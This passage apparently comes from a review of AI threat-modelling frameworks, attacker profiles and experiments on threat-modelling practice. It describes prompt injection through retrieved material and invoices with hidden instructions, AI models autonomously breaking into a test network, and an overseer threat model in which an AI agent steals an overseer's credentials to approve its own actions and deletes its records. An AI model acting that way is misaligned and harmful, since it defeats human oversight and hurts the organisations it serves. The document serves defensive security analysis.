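MITRE ATLAS applies the format of ATT&CK to attacks on AI, and adds tactics that ATT&CK doesn't have, such as gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. MITRE keeps expanding the catalogue, and in 2025 it added more techniques against agents, such as planting false entries in an agent's memory. Its case studies describe attacks step by step and name the attacker and target, but many of the attackers are researchers. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz note that ATLAS lacks a procedure for assessing a system, so a team has to combine it with another method.

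NIST's taxonomy is closer to the researchers' attacker model. NIST circulated a draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, in 2019 and has since replaced it. The March 2025 edition covers predictive AI, such as classifiers, and generative AI, such as chatbots, separately. It organises attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For generative AI, it adds the goal of misuse, where someone gets round a model's restrictions to harm others. It also includes the attacker's control over material the model reads while in use, which is necessary for prompt injection.

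This taxonomy uses "capabilities" differently from NIST's risk assessment guide, to mean things like control over training data or permission to send questions to the model. A fraudster with a free email account might score Very Low on the guide's capability scale and still have everything needed for a prompt injection. A team that uses both documents should record the two kinds of capability separately.

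In February 2025, OWASP published a 15-entry guide to threats against AI agents, and followed it in December with a top ten for agentic applications. The top ten includes hijacked goals, misused tools, stolen privileges, poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents. It also covers failures that spread from one agent to others and "rogue agents", which act outside their intended role. A team can use these entries without first deciding whether an attacker is involved. OWASP describes how the threats arise and how to reduce them, but doesn't grade the people who might exploit them.

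MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in February 2025, divides a system of agents into seven layers. For the company that uses an AI assistant to process invoices, they might be:

1. Foundation models: the language model.
2. Data operations: the archive of past invoices and supplier records.
3. Agent frameworks: the software through which the model calls the payment tool.
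4. Deployment and infrastructure: the servers.
5. Evaluation and observability: logs and tests.
6. Security and compliance: access rules and audits, which apply to all the other layers.
7. Agent ecosystem: the users, suppliers and other agents that deal with the assistant.

The team looks for threats within each layer and then for threats that cross layers. A false supplier record in the data layer could lead the agent layer to prepare a wrong payment, while a gap in the logs keeps anyone from finding out why. Separate reviews of the three layers might not connect these problems. Because the layers don't describe attackers, the company would still have to judge which threats somebody is likely to attempt in order to rank them.

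### Attacks on the people who supervise AI

Many organisations rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An attacker can target this overseer instead of the AI. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) therefore draw the overseers as a process on a data-flow diagram, along with the AI system, the software the overseers use, ordinary users, managers and an outside advisory board.

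One framework for human oversight of AI covers the usual confidentiality, integrity and availability, and adds four things an overseer needs: understanding of the AI, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. It then uses STRIDE to classify the threats to these. In a spoofing attack, a criminal might trick an overseer into revealing a password. A denial-of-service attack might cut off the overseers' network so that they can't stop the AI. Tampering might involve poisoning the training data, which would leave overseers with a wrong idea of how the AI behaves.

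Bribery and coercion are harder to fit into STRIDE. Ditz and colleagues put both under repudiation, because an overseer who breaks the rules could change the logs to hide it. The extra assets are more informative here because they separate bribery, which corrupts the overseer's intentions, from coercion, which takes away their control. For the invoice approver, a second signature might help against both, but a confidential way to report threats would help only someone who still wants to do the job properly.

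Ditz and colleagues' examples of attackers include foreign governments, criminals seeking a ransom, and the AI system itself. An agent that pursues its own objectives might steal an overseer's credentials to approve its own actions, or delete the records of what it did. The same system can therefore be both an asset on the diagram and an attacker.

The analysis covers human oversight in general, so an organisation has to add the details of its own system. It also doesn't estimate how often anyone bribes or threatens overseers. But it shows that adding a human check can create a new target, which an analyst might miss if they treat the approver only as a safeguard.

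### Mapping who can influence an AI system

Security testers usually count a break-in as a success when they gain access to something they shouldn't. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that this test misses attacks that work through what an AI system reads. In their example, an attacker plants instructions in material that is later retrieved by an assistant that sorts security alerts. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident without telling a human analyst, so it has failed at its job although no password has leaked and no server has gone down.

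They propose starting with an objective precise enough to test, such as "no serious incident may be closed without a human's agreement". The tester then identifies the AI's part in meeting it and maps every way an attacker could influence that behaviour. The map depends on the attacker's role. For the invoice assistant, it could include:

| Role | What they might influence | Example |
|---|---|---|
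| Member of the public | Messages, uploaded files and web pages | Sends an invoice with hidden instructions |
| Insider | Internal records, training labels and feedback | Changes a supplier's bank details |
| Software or data supplier | Datasets, add-ons and outside services | Provides a currency tool that returns instructions with its answers |
| Someone on the premises | Objects, signs and sensors | Swaps a paper invoice before an employee scans it |

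Next, the tester defines what counts as failure, tries the attacks and reports the evidence. Because the same input can produce different outputs, Allahbakhsh and colleagues want reports to include the number of attempts, the success rate and the conditions. An attack that works in 12 of 40 attempts could matter a great deal if each success costs €50,000, but a tester who tried it only once would probably see it fail.

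They also separate attacks from other errors. If the assistant misreads a genuine invoice, the error is a quality control issue unless an attacker could plausibly cause it. If an attacker can change the assistant's behaviour but hasn't yet made it miss an objective, the tester reports a susceptibility. Testers therefore avoid counting every odd answer as a security breach, but a company would need another analysis for accidents, including those that pass through the same weak approval step.

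The map complements the mathematical attacker model well because it shows which inputs a given person could realistically change. It is less useful for judging whether that person would want to change them. For example, every supplier can send the company an invoice, but very few are likely to hide instructions in one.

### What the frameworks record about attackers

The frameworks most often omit the attacker's identity. Ten of the 14 below have no step for it, eight have none for capability and eight have none for intent. A team that needs this information could add NIST's attacker scales or a library like Intel's. "None" again means the standard procedure has no step for the item.

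| Framework | Cause of failure | Identity | Capability | Intent | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model in machine-learning research | Deliberate attacks | None | Knowledge of the model and access to data | The error wanted, but not the motive | A model, or particular inputs or users |
| Microsoft's 2019 failure modes | Intentional and unintentional failures | None | Whether the attack needs unauthorised access | Only whether the failure is intentional | A model, its data and its supply chain |
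| Microsoft's later guidance | Attacks and accidental misuse | An open question about the adversary | None | An open question about their aims | Assets, including users' safety and trust |
| Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI | Ways each asset can fail | None | None | None | Assets from each stage of development |
| The 2026 STRIDE-AI | Attacks, in six categories | None | Expertise, resources and tools needed | None | Five layers of the system |
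| ASTRIDE | Attacks, in seven categories | None | None | None | Components of a system diagram |
| ThreatFinderAI | Threats from public catalogues | None | None | None | A key asset and its security property |
| CORTEX | Failures and attacks from incident records | None | None | None | The AI system and its setting |
| MITRE ATLAS | Deliberate attacks | In case studies only | Techniques | Short-term aims | AI systems, with specific targets in case studies |
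| NIST's AI attack taxonomy | Deliberate attacks | None | Knowledge and access | The type of violation or misuse | The type of AI and stage of learning |
| OWASP's agent guidance | Attacks and misbehaving agents | None | None | None | Agents' goals, tools, memory and messages |
| MAESTRO | Threats within and across layers | None | None | None | Seven layers of an agent system |
| Threat model of human oversight | Attacks, including by the AI itself | Examples, such as criminals and states | None | Examples, such as ransom | Overseers and the systems they use |
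| Influence map for AI testing | Attacks only | The attacker's role | Access and abilities, stated before the test | None | An objective the system must meet |

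## How AI developers and researchers describe attackers

A company that trains its own AI models has to specify who might attack them when it decides how heavily to guard them and whether to release them, although most of those frameworks leave the attacker unspecified. Outsiders mostly learn which attackers the company has in mind from its published documents. These contain only what the company chose to put in writing, and its testers may work from a far more detailed profile or from none.

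### RAND's five tiers

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) for RAND, a US research organisation, to show how much security it takes to stop different kinds of thief. They sort operations into five tiers of "operational capacity" (OC). Each tier covers operations roughly as capable as the one listed for it in the table, or somewhat less capable.

| Tier | People | Budget | Time | Starting position | Examples |
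|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several days | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Professional hackers working alone; low-priority attacks by capable groups |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Up to $1 million | Several months | Major attack infrastructure, no access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists; also insiders |
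| OC4 | 100, from several professions | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Years | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades | The few highest priorities of the most capable states |

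The tiers grade operations, so one attacker can appear in several. A skilled hacker who sends the same attack to thousands of companies is running an OC1 operation. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a handful of operations. The tier therefore depends partly on how much an attacker wants a particular target, although RAND doesn't score this separately. A developer that prepares for OC5 is assuming that its weights are among some government's top targets.

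Attackers' people, money and time increase together across RAND's categories, much as the properties in the IEC 62443 grades do. Insiders are the exception, because a disgruntled researcher has little money and no team but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because protecting against them takes about as much investment as protecting against a criminal syndicate, though some of the measures differ.

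Each tier has a matching security level. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop OC1 operations, one at SL2 can probably stop most OC2 operations, and so on. For the highest level, RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

### What RAND has revised since 2024

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five tiers to a different asset, the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. Weights are a file that a developer can keep on a few guarded servers, but know-how is also in documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an employee can reveal it in conversation.

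The researchers consulted 20 experts for a workshop in May 2025, half of them in person. The experts judged which attacks each tier could carry out and how well each set of defences would hold up. The resulting catalogue has 44 methods of attack. Six of them, such as reading a colleague's screen over their shoulder, are specific to know-how.

The experts considered several attacks feasible even at OC1, including using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems, tricking employees, getting information from former employees and tampering with software the company downloads. These attacks succeed mainly because the defender makes mistakes. Tampering with hardware before delivery is much harder for the two lowest tiers. The estimate therefore depends on the defender's mistakes as well as the attacker's tier, because a careless employee can make it possible for an amateur to obtain a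 valuable secret.

Developers can set different security levels for different assets. A developer that thinks thieves are more likely to go after its weights than its know-how might protect the weights at level 4 and the know-how at level 2. Level 2 mostly involves good habits, such as sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds monitoring for insider threats and a ban on personal devices for AI research. At level 4, researchers work on networks with no outside connection and follow strict rules about foreign travel, which would change daily life at most companies.

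The tiers measure an attacker's ability to steal, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen know-how is worth much more to some thieves than to others. A training method is of little use without computing power, data and engineers, though a thief who lacks them could sell it to someone who has them. A developer would need to consider the value of the know-how to each attacker separately from the attacker's tier.

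The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns RAND's top security level into 43 controls. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to arrange.

### Attackers in developers' safety policies

RAND's tiers mainly concern theft. Developers discuss misuse in their frontier safety policies, which set out the safeguards they will add if a model becomes capable of causing severe harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects the descriptions of attackers from twelve developers' policies, in the versions published by 21 April 2026. It covers misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

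These eight described attackers for at least one of the two:

| Developer and policy date | Weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Anthropic, March and April 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds, alone or in fairly small teams; for novel weapons, expert-backed teams with moderate or greater resources | None |
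| G42, February 2025 | Someone with "only introductory biology experience"; "a determined actor" | "a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic, July 2024 | A malicious expert or non-expert | A malicious expert; a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta, April 2026 | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups with high skill | Only a comparison with expert teams working for a month or more |
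| Microsoft, February 2025 | People with a general science education; experts with PhDs | Low-skilled and low-to-medium-skilled actors; "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant background; experts; non-state actors; terrorists | "unilateral actors"; professional hackers |

Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attackers for either kind of misuse, and xAI described none for cyberattacks.

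A tester could use Magic's description of the undergraduate almost unchanged. It gives an education, a deadline and a budget, so the tester could recruit computer science students and allow them that much time and computing. "Well-resourced" is much harder to use because it could cover budgets that differ by a factor of a thousand. RAND applies it to terrorist organisations in OC3, where budgets go up to $1 million. Google DeepMind applies it to states, and RAND allows up to $1 billion for a state's top-priority operations.

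The missing details can change the result of a test. Zhang asks whether testers should give a model five attempts at a task or 100. If a model has a 3% chance of succeeding on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 14% with five attempts (1 − 0.97⁵) and 95% with 100 (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). One tester could report that a "well-resourced" attacker would probably fail, and another that the attacker would almost certainly succeed, without either contradicting the policy.

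Important decisions can depend on the phrases developers use to describe attackers. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Readers can't tell whether that means a budget of $5 million or $500 million.

Several of the policies also promise realistic tests. Meta wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries", and OpenAI aims for the high end of the effort it expects from people trying to misuse a model. Zhang points out that nobody can check whether a test is realistic if the developer hasn't described the attacker.

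Google DeepMind uses RAND's tiers more specifically, arguing in its policy that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have few or moderate resources, and so probably lack an OC3 group's ability to steal the weights. If so, a developer worried mainly about those people needs less protection against theft. But this assumes that a more capable thief wouldn't sell the weights to them or post the weights online.

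The survey contains the least information about developers that release their models' weights for anyone to download. Zhang notes that major ones such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published descriptions of attackers. These developers arguably need such descriptions more than anyone, since they can't recall a model or block a user after release.

### Six attributes instead of one label

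Zhang proposes replacing the labels with six separate ratings. Technical sophistication means skill with AI, while prior knowledge means what the attacker knows about subjects such as biology or hacking without a model's help. Infrastructure means what the attacker already has, and money means what they could spend to get more of it.

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic: writes prompts in existing products | Intermediate: runs their own copy of a model | Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models | Expert: alters a model's weights | Pioneer: does what the field thought impossible |
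| Prior knowledge | Uninformed | Aware: can follow a protocol | Educated: can plan an approach | Skilled: can carry it out and fix problems alone | Authoritative: has intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | Siloed: up to about four people | Group: about 4–12, with an informal leader | Specialised: 12–30, with defined roles | Structured: 30–100, under central command | Institutional: 100 or more, with lasting records |
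| Infrastructure | General: what anyone can get | Privileged: access to restricted facilities | Dedicated: their own purpose-built facilities | Extensive: large, permanent facilities | – |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1 million–$10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

An attacker can score high on one attribute and low on another, so the scheme allows 12,500 profiles (5⁵ combinations of ratings for five attributes, multiplied by four for infrastructure). By comparison, RAND has five tiers and Intel's library has 22 archetypes.

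The money ratings are based on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. In 2026 prices, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. The evidence for the time ratings is weaker. Zhang uses records of how long people spent planning for terrorism, and how long intruders were inside a network before anyone noticed for hacking (a median of 14 days in 2025). He acknowledges that these are different phases of an attack. Hackers who prepared for six months and were caught after a week would count as a one-week operation in the hacking data.

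Zhang fills in two example profiles. One is a microbiology graduate with extremist views who works alone in a shared university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals who rent their infrastructure and want quick money.

| Attribute | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 2, intermediate | 3, advanced |
| Prior knowledge | 3, educated | 2, aware |
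| Organisation | 1, siloed | 2, group |
| Infrastructure | 2, privileged | 3, dedicated |
| Money | 1, under $1,000 | 3, $50,000–$1 million |
| Time | 4, one to six months | 2, a day to a week |

A policy might call both the researcher and the criminals "moderately capable", but they require different tests. The researcher already knows the biology, so a quiz about microbes would reveal little. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps experts, such as PhD holders, plan and organise a project. The criminals have money and some skill with AI but know little about their target, so their test should measure whether the model speeds up their research on it. That test could run over several sessions, as their work would.

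The examples also show how easily two people could fill in the form differently. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which sounds like a 1 for technical sophistication, but he gives a 2, the rating for someone who runs their own copy of a model. The difference matters because a chatbot company can filter requests and ban users, and someone running their own copy avoids both. The criminals' rented infrastructure also seems a poor match for a 3, which is supposed to mean facilities they control themselves. Zhang checked the scheme against 13 criteria from a standard method for building taxonomies, but he doesn't report having other people rate the same attacker and comparing their answers.

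The ratings leave out intent and targets. Zhang's descriptions mention the researcher's ideology and the criminals' greed, but neither appears in the codes. If a competitor hired the same five hackers to steal a secret formula, their ratings could stay the same, although they would attack a different company, take different files and try harder to remain unnoticed. Sandia's levels also leave out attackers' goals. This omission does little harm when someone is designing a test of what a model could help a given person do, but it matters more when a developer decides whether to release the model, because that decision also depends on how many such people want to cause harm and whom they want to harm.

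Zhang wants developers to publish full profiles in their policies and then state, for each new model, how the tests matched them. Outside auditors would check both, and a public register would record the profile before anyone knew the results. Medical and economic researchers already register trials in this way, which makes it harder to change what a trial is meant to test after seeing the results.

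### Shared labels and official threats

Security teams already have a common format for exchanging information about attackers, STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). Zhang describes three vocabularies from version 2.1. One lists 12 types of attacker, such as criminal, hacker and terrorist. Another lists seven roles: agent, director, independent, infrastructure architect, infrastructure operator, malware author and sponsor. The third lists seven levels of sophistication, from "none" through "expert" to "strategic". Zhang based his own ratings for technical sophistication on these levels.

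Like the Diamond Model, the STIX roles separate whoever carries out an attack from whoever is behind it, which Zhang's six ratings don't do. But Zhang considers the STIX terms better suited to labelling reports than to designing tests. A bank warned about an "advanced criminal" can search for similar warnings, but a tester would still have to choose a budget and a deadline.

Nuclear regulators go further and set a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers a site's defences must be able to withstand. RAND's tiers could be the starting point for a similar description in AI. At present developers choose which attackers to prepare for, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level of protection would require without recommending one. In another report, RAND draws lessons for AI security from the rules for nuclear, chemical and health-care companies, and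 concludes that such rules need capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance and means of enforcement. A regulator that set a design basis threat for AI would also have to revise it often, because AI is changing what attackers can do.

### When AI supplies the skill

Recent tests of AI models raise doubts about an assumption behind both RAND's tiers and Zhang's ratings, that an attacker with little skill, money or time can't achieve much.

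The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to test how far a model can get through an attack by itself. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which took five months to build and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

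Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The network had automatic defences but no security staff watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold, although they had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users to trick, which removed some routes of attack as well as some complications. The models had no internet access.

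This would be an OC1 operation if judged only by money and time. It took less than a day and cost less than $1,000, which would pay for nearly six median runs. But RAND's OC1 attacker starts with no access to the organisation, whereas the models started partly inside. A fair comparison would need a run from outside the network, which AISI plans to test separately in the next version.

However, the models' skill was well above OC1. AISI observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen before on its simulated networks. If someone with no knowledge of hacking gave one of the models a goal and left it to work, that person would score 1 on Zhang's scheme for everything except infrastructure, where the foothold and the unrestricted model might raise the score to 2.

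AI affects the two schemes differently. Zhang defines prior knowledge as what attackers know without AI, so the rating is still accurate, but it now indicates little about what they can achieve, which his tests are meant to measure. He cites a 2026 trial in which novices with AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. RAND compares each operation with a team of people. If a model lets one person do the work of ten professionals, the operation belongs in OC3 even if it costs $168. A developer can still use the tiers to describe an attack, but can't assume that someone with a small budget and no team will remain in the bottom tier.

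An attacker's money and skill are also harder to separate than they were. Zhang cites AISI research in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers let them generate more text, which costs more. An attacker can therefore pay for more skill without having to find and trust an expert.

Evidence from outside the Zero Energy test supports the same conclusion. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model saving time and money by building on a break-in that a different model had started. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined a year of cases in which attackers had used AI, and question the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques they use, shows how dangerous they are. The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, considers it highly likely that AI tools will enable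 more states and other groups to break into systems.

The upper tiers of RAND's scale still describe advantages that few attackers have, but the boundaries between the lower tiers look much less secure. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on challenges that involve finding new vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the highest category, "Elite". A model also can't give an amateur an intelligence agency's legal cover, its informants or the access it has built up over decades. The experts behind RAND's 2026 report met in May 2025, long before GPT-6 Astra existed, so their estimates of what amateurs can do may already be too low.

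For the lower tiers, it may now be more informative to ask which models an attacker can use, and with what safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with tighter limits on risky hacking help than the version AISI tested, and it vets people who want broader access. An ordinary criminal would have to get past those limits or find another model. But in 2026 AISI found that leading downloadable models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027, and OpenAI's vetting would not affect people who used that model.

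## Experiments and surveys on threat modelling in practice

A framework helps only if its users find the threats that matter. Researchers have tested this mainly with students and ordinary software. Most of the experiments predate 2025, so they largely show what people achieved before they could ask an AI model for a list of threats.

### How many threats people miss

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how well 57 master's students in computer science could use STRIDE. In the first two years of the study, 41 of them worked in ten teams on a system for publishing newspapers online that had no security controls yet. They had more training than Microsoft's practitioners usually got. They began in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish at home.

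To mark the reports, two of the researchers went through STRIDE's catalogue of threats and agreed which ones applied to the system. A team's threat counted as correct if it matched one of these, fitted the stated assumptions and was realistic. An applicable threat counted as missed if the team gave no example of it.

| | Correct | Missed | Incorrect | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten teams | 21.1 | 38.7 | 4.9 | 64% |
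| Team that found the most | 53 | 2 | 15 | 4% |
| Team that found the fewest | 8 | 52 | 7 | 87% |

In the third year, another 16 students analysed a version with login and access controls. They missed 69%.

These percentages depend on how the researchers counted. A full list of every threat to every element of a team's diagram would have had 214 entries on average, and 21 correct threats would have been only 10% of that. The researchers rejected this measure because the teams had followed Microsoft's advice to describe a repeated threat once rather than for every data flow. The catalogue also limits what the study can show, because a genuine threat missing from it counted as incorrect if a team thought of it and didn't count at all if no team did.

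The average team spent 25 hours on the task, about half of it writing up the results. Finding one correct threat took about 33 minutes, but teams that worked longer didn't find more. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that rated the threat-finding step as harder tended to find more threats. This result is tentative because there were only ten teams, but it suggests that a team can't answer "Did we do a good job?" just by asking its members how confident they feel.

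In the same study, the third-year teams also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first, none of them specified how the system should check users' identities, although the researchers had explicitly asked for this. Afterwards, they required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and monitoring for suspicious logins. There was no comparison group, so the teams might have improved on a second attempt anyway. Still, these requirements are closer to real protection than a count of threats is, because listing a threat doesn't protect anyone until someone changes the system.

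Marking rules can make a large difference to how many threats count as correct. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 master's students, mostly in pairs, had about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system. One group checked each element of the diagram, and the other checked each interaction between elements. On average, 40% of a team's threats were correct in the first group and 43% in the second, and one team got 7 right and 63 wrong. The average was 81% in the first two years of Scandariato and colleagues' study. Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as wrong if it had no description, even when the team had put it in the right place.

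The original experiment had 110 students in larger teams with about twice as much time, and the figures were 62% and 58%. Neither experiment found a significant difference in accuracy between the two variants, and the second couldn't show that they were equivalent. A company therefore has little evidence for choosing between them. Mbaka and Tuma chose not to count missed threats, so their study has no figure to compare with the 64%.

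In both experiments, the students identified fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than threats in the other four categories. This is a concern for AI assistants, since elevation of privilege is the category that can lead a team to consider prompt injection. The gap is partly harmless, because STRIDE looks for elevation of privilege only in processes and a diagram therefore has fewer places to find it. But Mbaka and Tuma also suspect that students didn't clearly understand how someone could exploit a vulnerability to gain privileges.

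### Comparisons between methods

Opdahl and Sindre (2009) compared attack trees with misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse each function of a system. According to Scandariato and colleagues, the 63 students in the experiment may have found more threats with attack trees, but they preferred neither method. Opdahl and Sindre didn't assess whether the threats were correct or relevant, so any extra threats might have been mistakes. The share of threats the students missed is also unknown.

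*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* describes a similar experiment with practitioners in their own workplaces. Attack trees again tended to produce more threats, but misuse cases produced more threats from the early stages of development. A team that chose its method only by the total number of threats could miss these. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) notes that few researchers have made direct comparisons of this kind.

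Labunets and colleagues, whose work Mbaka and Tuma summarise, found that people identified threats more effectively with a diagram-based method than with a text-based one, but when they repeated the experiment, the two methods produced threats of statistically equivalent quality. Scandariato and colleagues list two further student experiments, with 75 and 33 participants, in which misuse cases did about as well as a competing method at finding threats. In the smaller experiment, however, the competing method led to significantly more ideas for defences.

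A simple count also gives a trivial threat the same weight as a disastrous one. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues therefore looked at high-priority threats separately. They recruited 15 practitioners from two automotive companies. At each company, one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE, a version in which the team first marks the most important assets and then analyses only the parts of the system that handle them. One of the systems lets a driver update a truck's software from a phone. If the main worry is that someone could alter the software, an eSTRIDE team can skip denial of service and information disclosure.

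The STRIDE and eSTRIDE teams found the same number of threats in a given time, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones, though no sooner. The STRIDE teams found more threats of medium and low priority. With only four teams, one or two good analysts could account for the difference. eSTRIDE also assumes that the serious threats are near the important assets. Tuma and colleagues didn't test this, though they saw nothing that contradicted it. If the result holds, a team can focus better on high-priority threats by thinking about assets, without first describing any attackers.

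Other researchers have tried to teach students to notice threats that arise between components. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reports scores from 0 to 3 for 15 student projects from three semesters at Purdue University. All the students had learned STRIDE, and those in the last semester also had a lecture on thinking about systems as a whole. The five projects from that semester averaged 2.8 for how they treated relationships between components, compared with 1.4 in each of the earlier semesters.

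But the instructor had also introduced new software and added a question to the assignment that asked students for a risk that "emerges from the interaction of multiple components". The question alone could explain much of the improvement. That would still be useful to know, since adding a question to a form takes much less work than teaching a course.

Joint safety and security methods have been tested even less. The comparisons of STPA-Sec with CHASSIS, and with the version by Yu and colleagues, show which method found more problems in a car system, but not how many problems both methods missed. Mbaka and Tuma describe an experiment that compared two kinds of fault tree, first with 7 PhD candidates and then with 11 practitioners. It found no major difference in the quality of the results, but it covered only safety. To test a joint method properly, researchers would need a reference answer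 that included accidents, attacks and combinations of the two. For the invoice assistant, one such combination would be a tired approver missing a fraudster's change.

### Whether attacker profiles help

None of these experiments tested whether adding attacker profiles to an existing method improves the result, and nobody appears to have run such a test. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes the closest study, which the Software Engineering Institute ran with more than 250 participants, from beginners to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to a drone or an aircraft maintenance app, then learned another method and applied it to the other system.

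The study compared three methods. The first was a simplified form of STRIDE. The second was Security Cards, a deck that prompts people to brainstorm about attackers' motives, resources and methods, and about how attacks could harm people. The third was Persona non Grata, in which a team invents attackers with motives, goals and skills, and works out what they would do.

One such attacker is Mike, who used to install radio-controlled sewage equipment for a town. He wants revenge on the town for turning him down for a job. His skills and grievance suggest a plan in which he steals a control computer and a radio from his former employer, disables the alarms at the pumping stations and makes the stations release sewage. Mead based him on a man convicted of doing this in Australia in 2000.

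The researchers compared the teams' answers with the types of threat that professionals had identified. No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. Teams using Security Cards collectively found the most types of threat, but their results varied greatly from team to team, as did those of teams using STRIDE. Teams using Persona non Grata found a narrower range of threats, but their answers were the most consistent from team to team. With some methods, there were types of threat that no team found.

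Several teams can therefore agree and still overlook the same threats. This fits Shostack's warning that knowing a lot about one group of attackers can make analysts overlook others. But the study can't show that profiles caused the narrow focus, because the methods differ in many other ways. Security Cards also cover attackers' motives and resources, yet they broadened the focus.

The measure also gives no credit for threats missing from the professionals' list, which serves as the reference answer. Some methods led teams to many types of threat that weren't on the list, and Mead says these may be mistakes or just unusual. An unusual threat might be what a company hopes to learn about from a threat model.

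In a follow-up, 108 students in teams of three or four used Persona non Grata on a drone system, and the researchers merged the teams' attacker profiles. The attackers described for one drone included an angry engineer, a bored and greedy pilot, an activist and a famous hacker, each with a different goal, such as taking control of the drone or ruining the company's reputation. Pooling the work of several teams may give attacker profiles more breadth, but the follow-up had no comparison group using another method.

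In a direct test, two groups would get the same system, checklist and amount of time, but only one would get attacker profiles. The test would also have to measure how well each group ranked its threats, because a group could rank them much better without finding any new ones.

### Tests on AI systems

Von der Assen and colleagues tested ThreatFinderAI, their asset-centred tool, on a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on that data. Four experts in security and data science first wrote a threat model by hand and identified 44 threats. Seven people with no security training then watched a video about the tool and applied it to the same platform.

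The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats. Two of the four had master's degrees in data science, one had studied software, and one was a pharmacist who had little understanding of AI and struggled to identify the assets.

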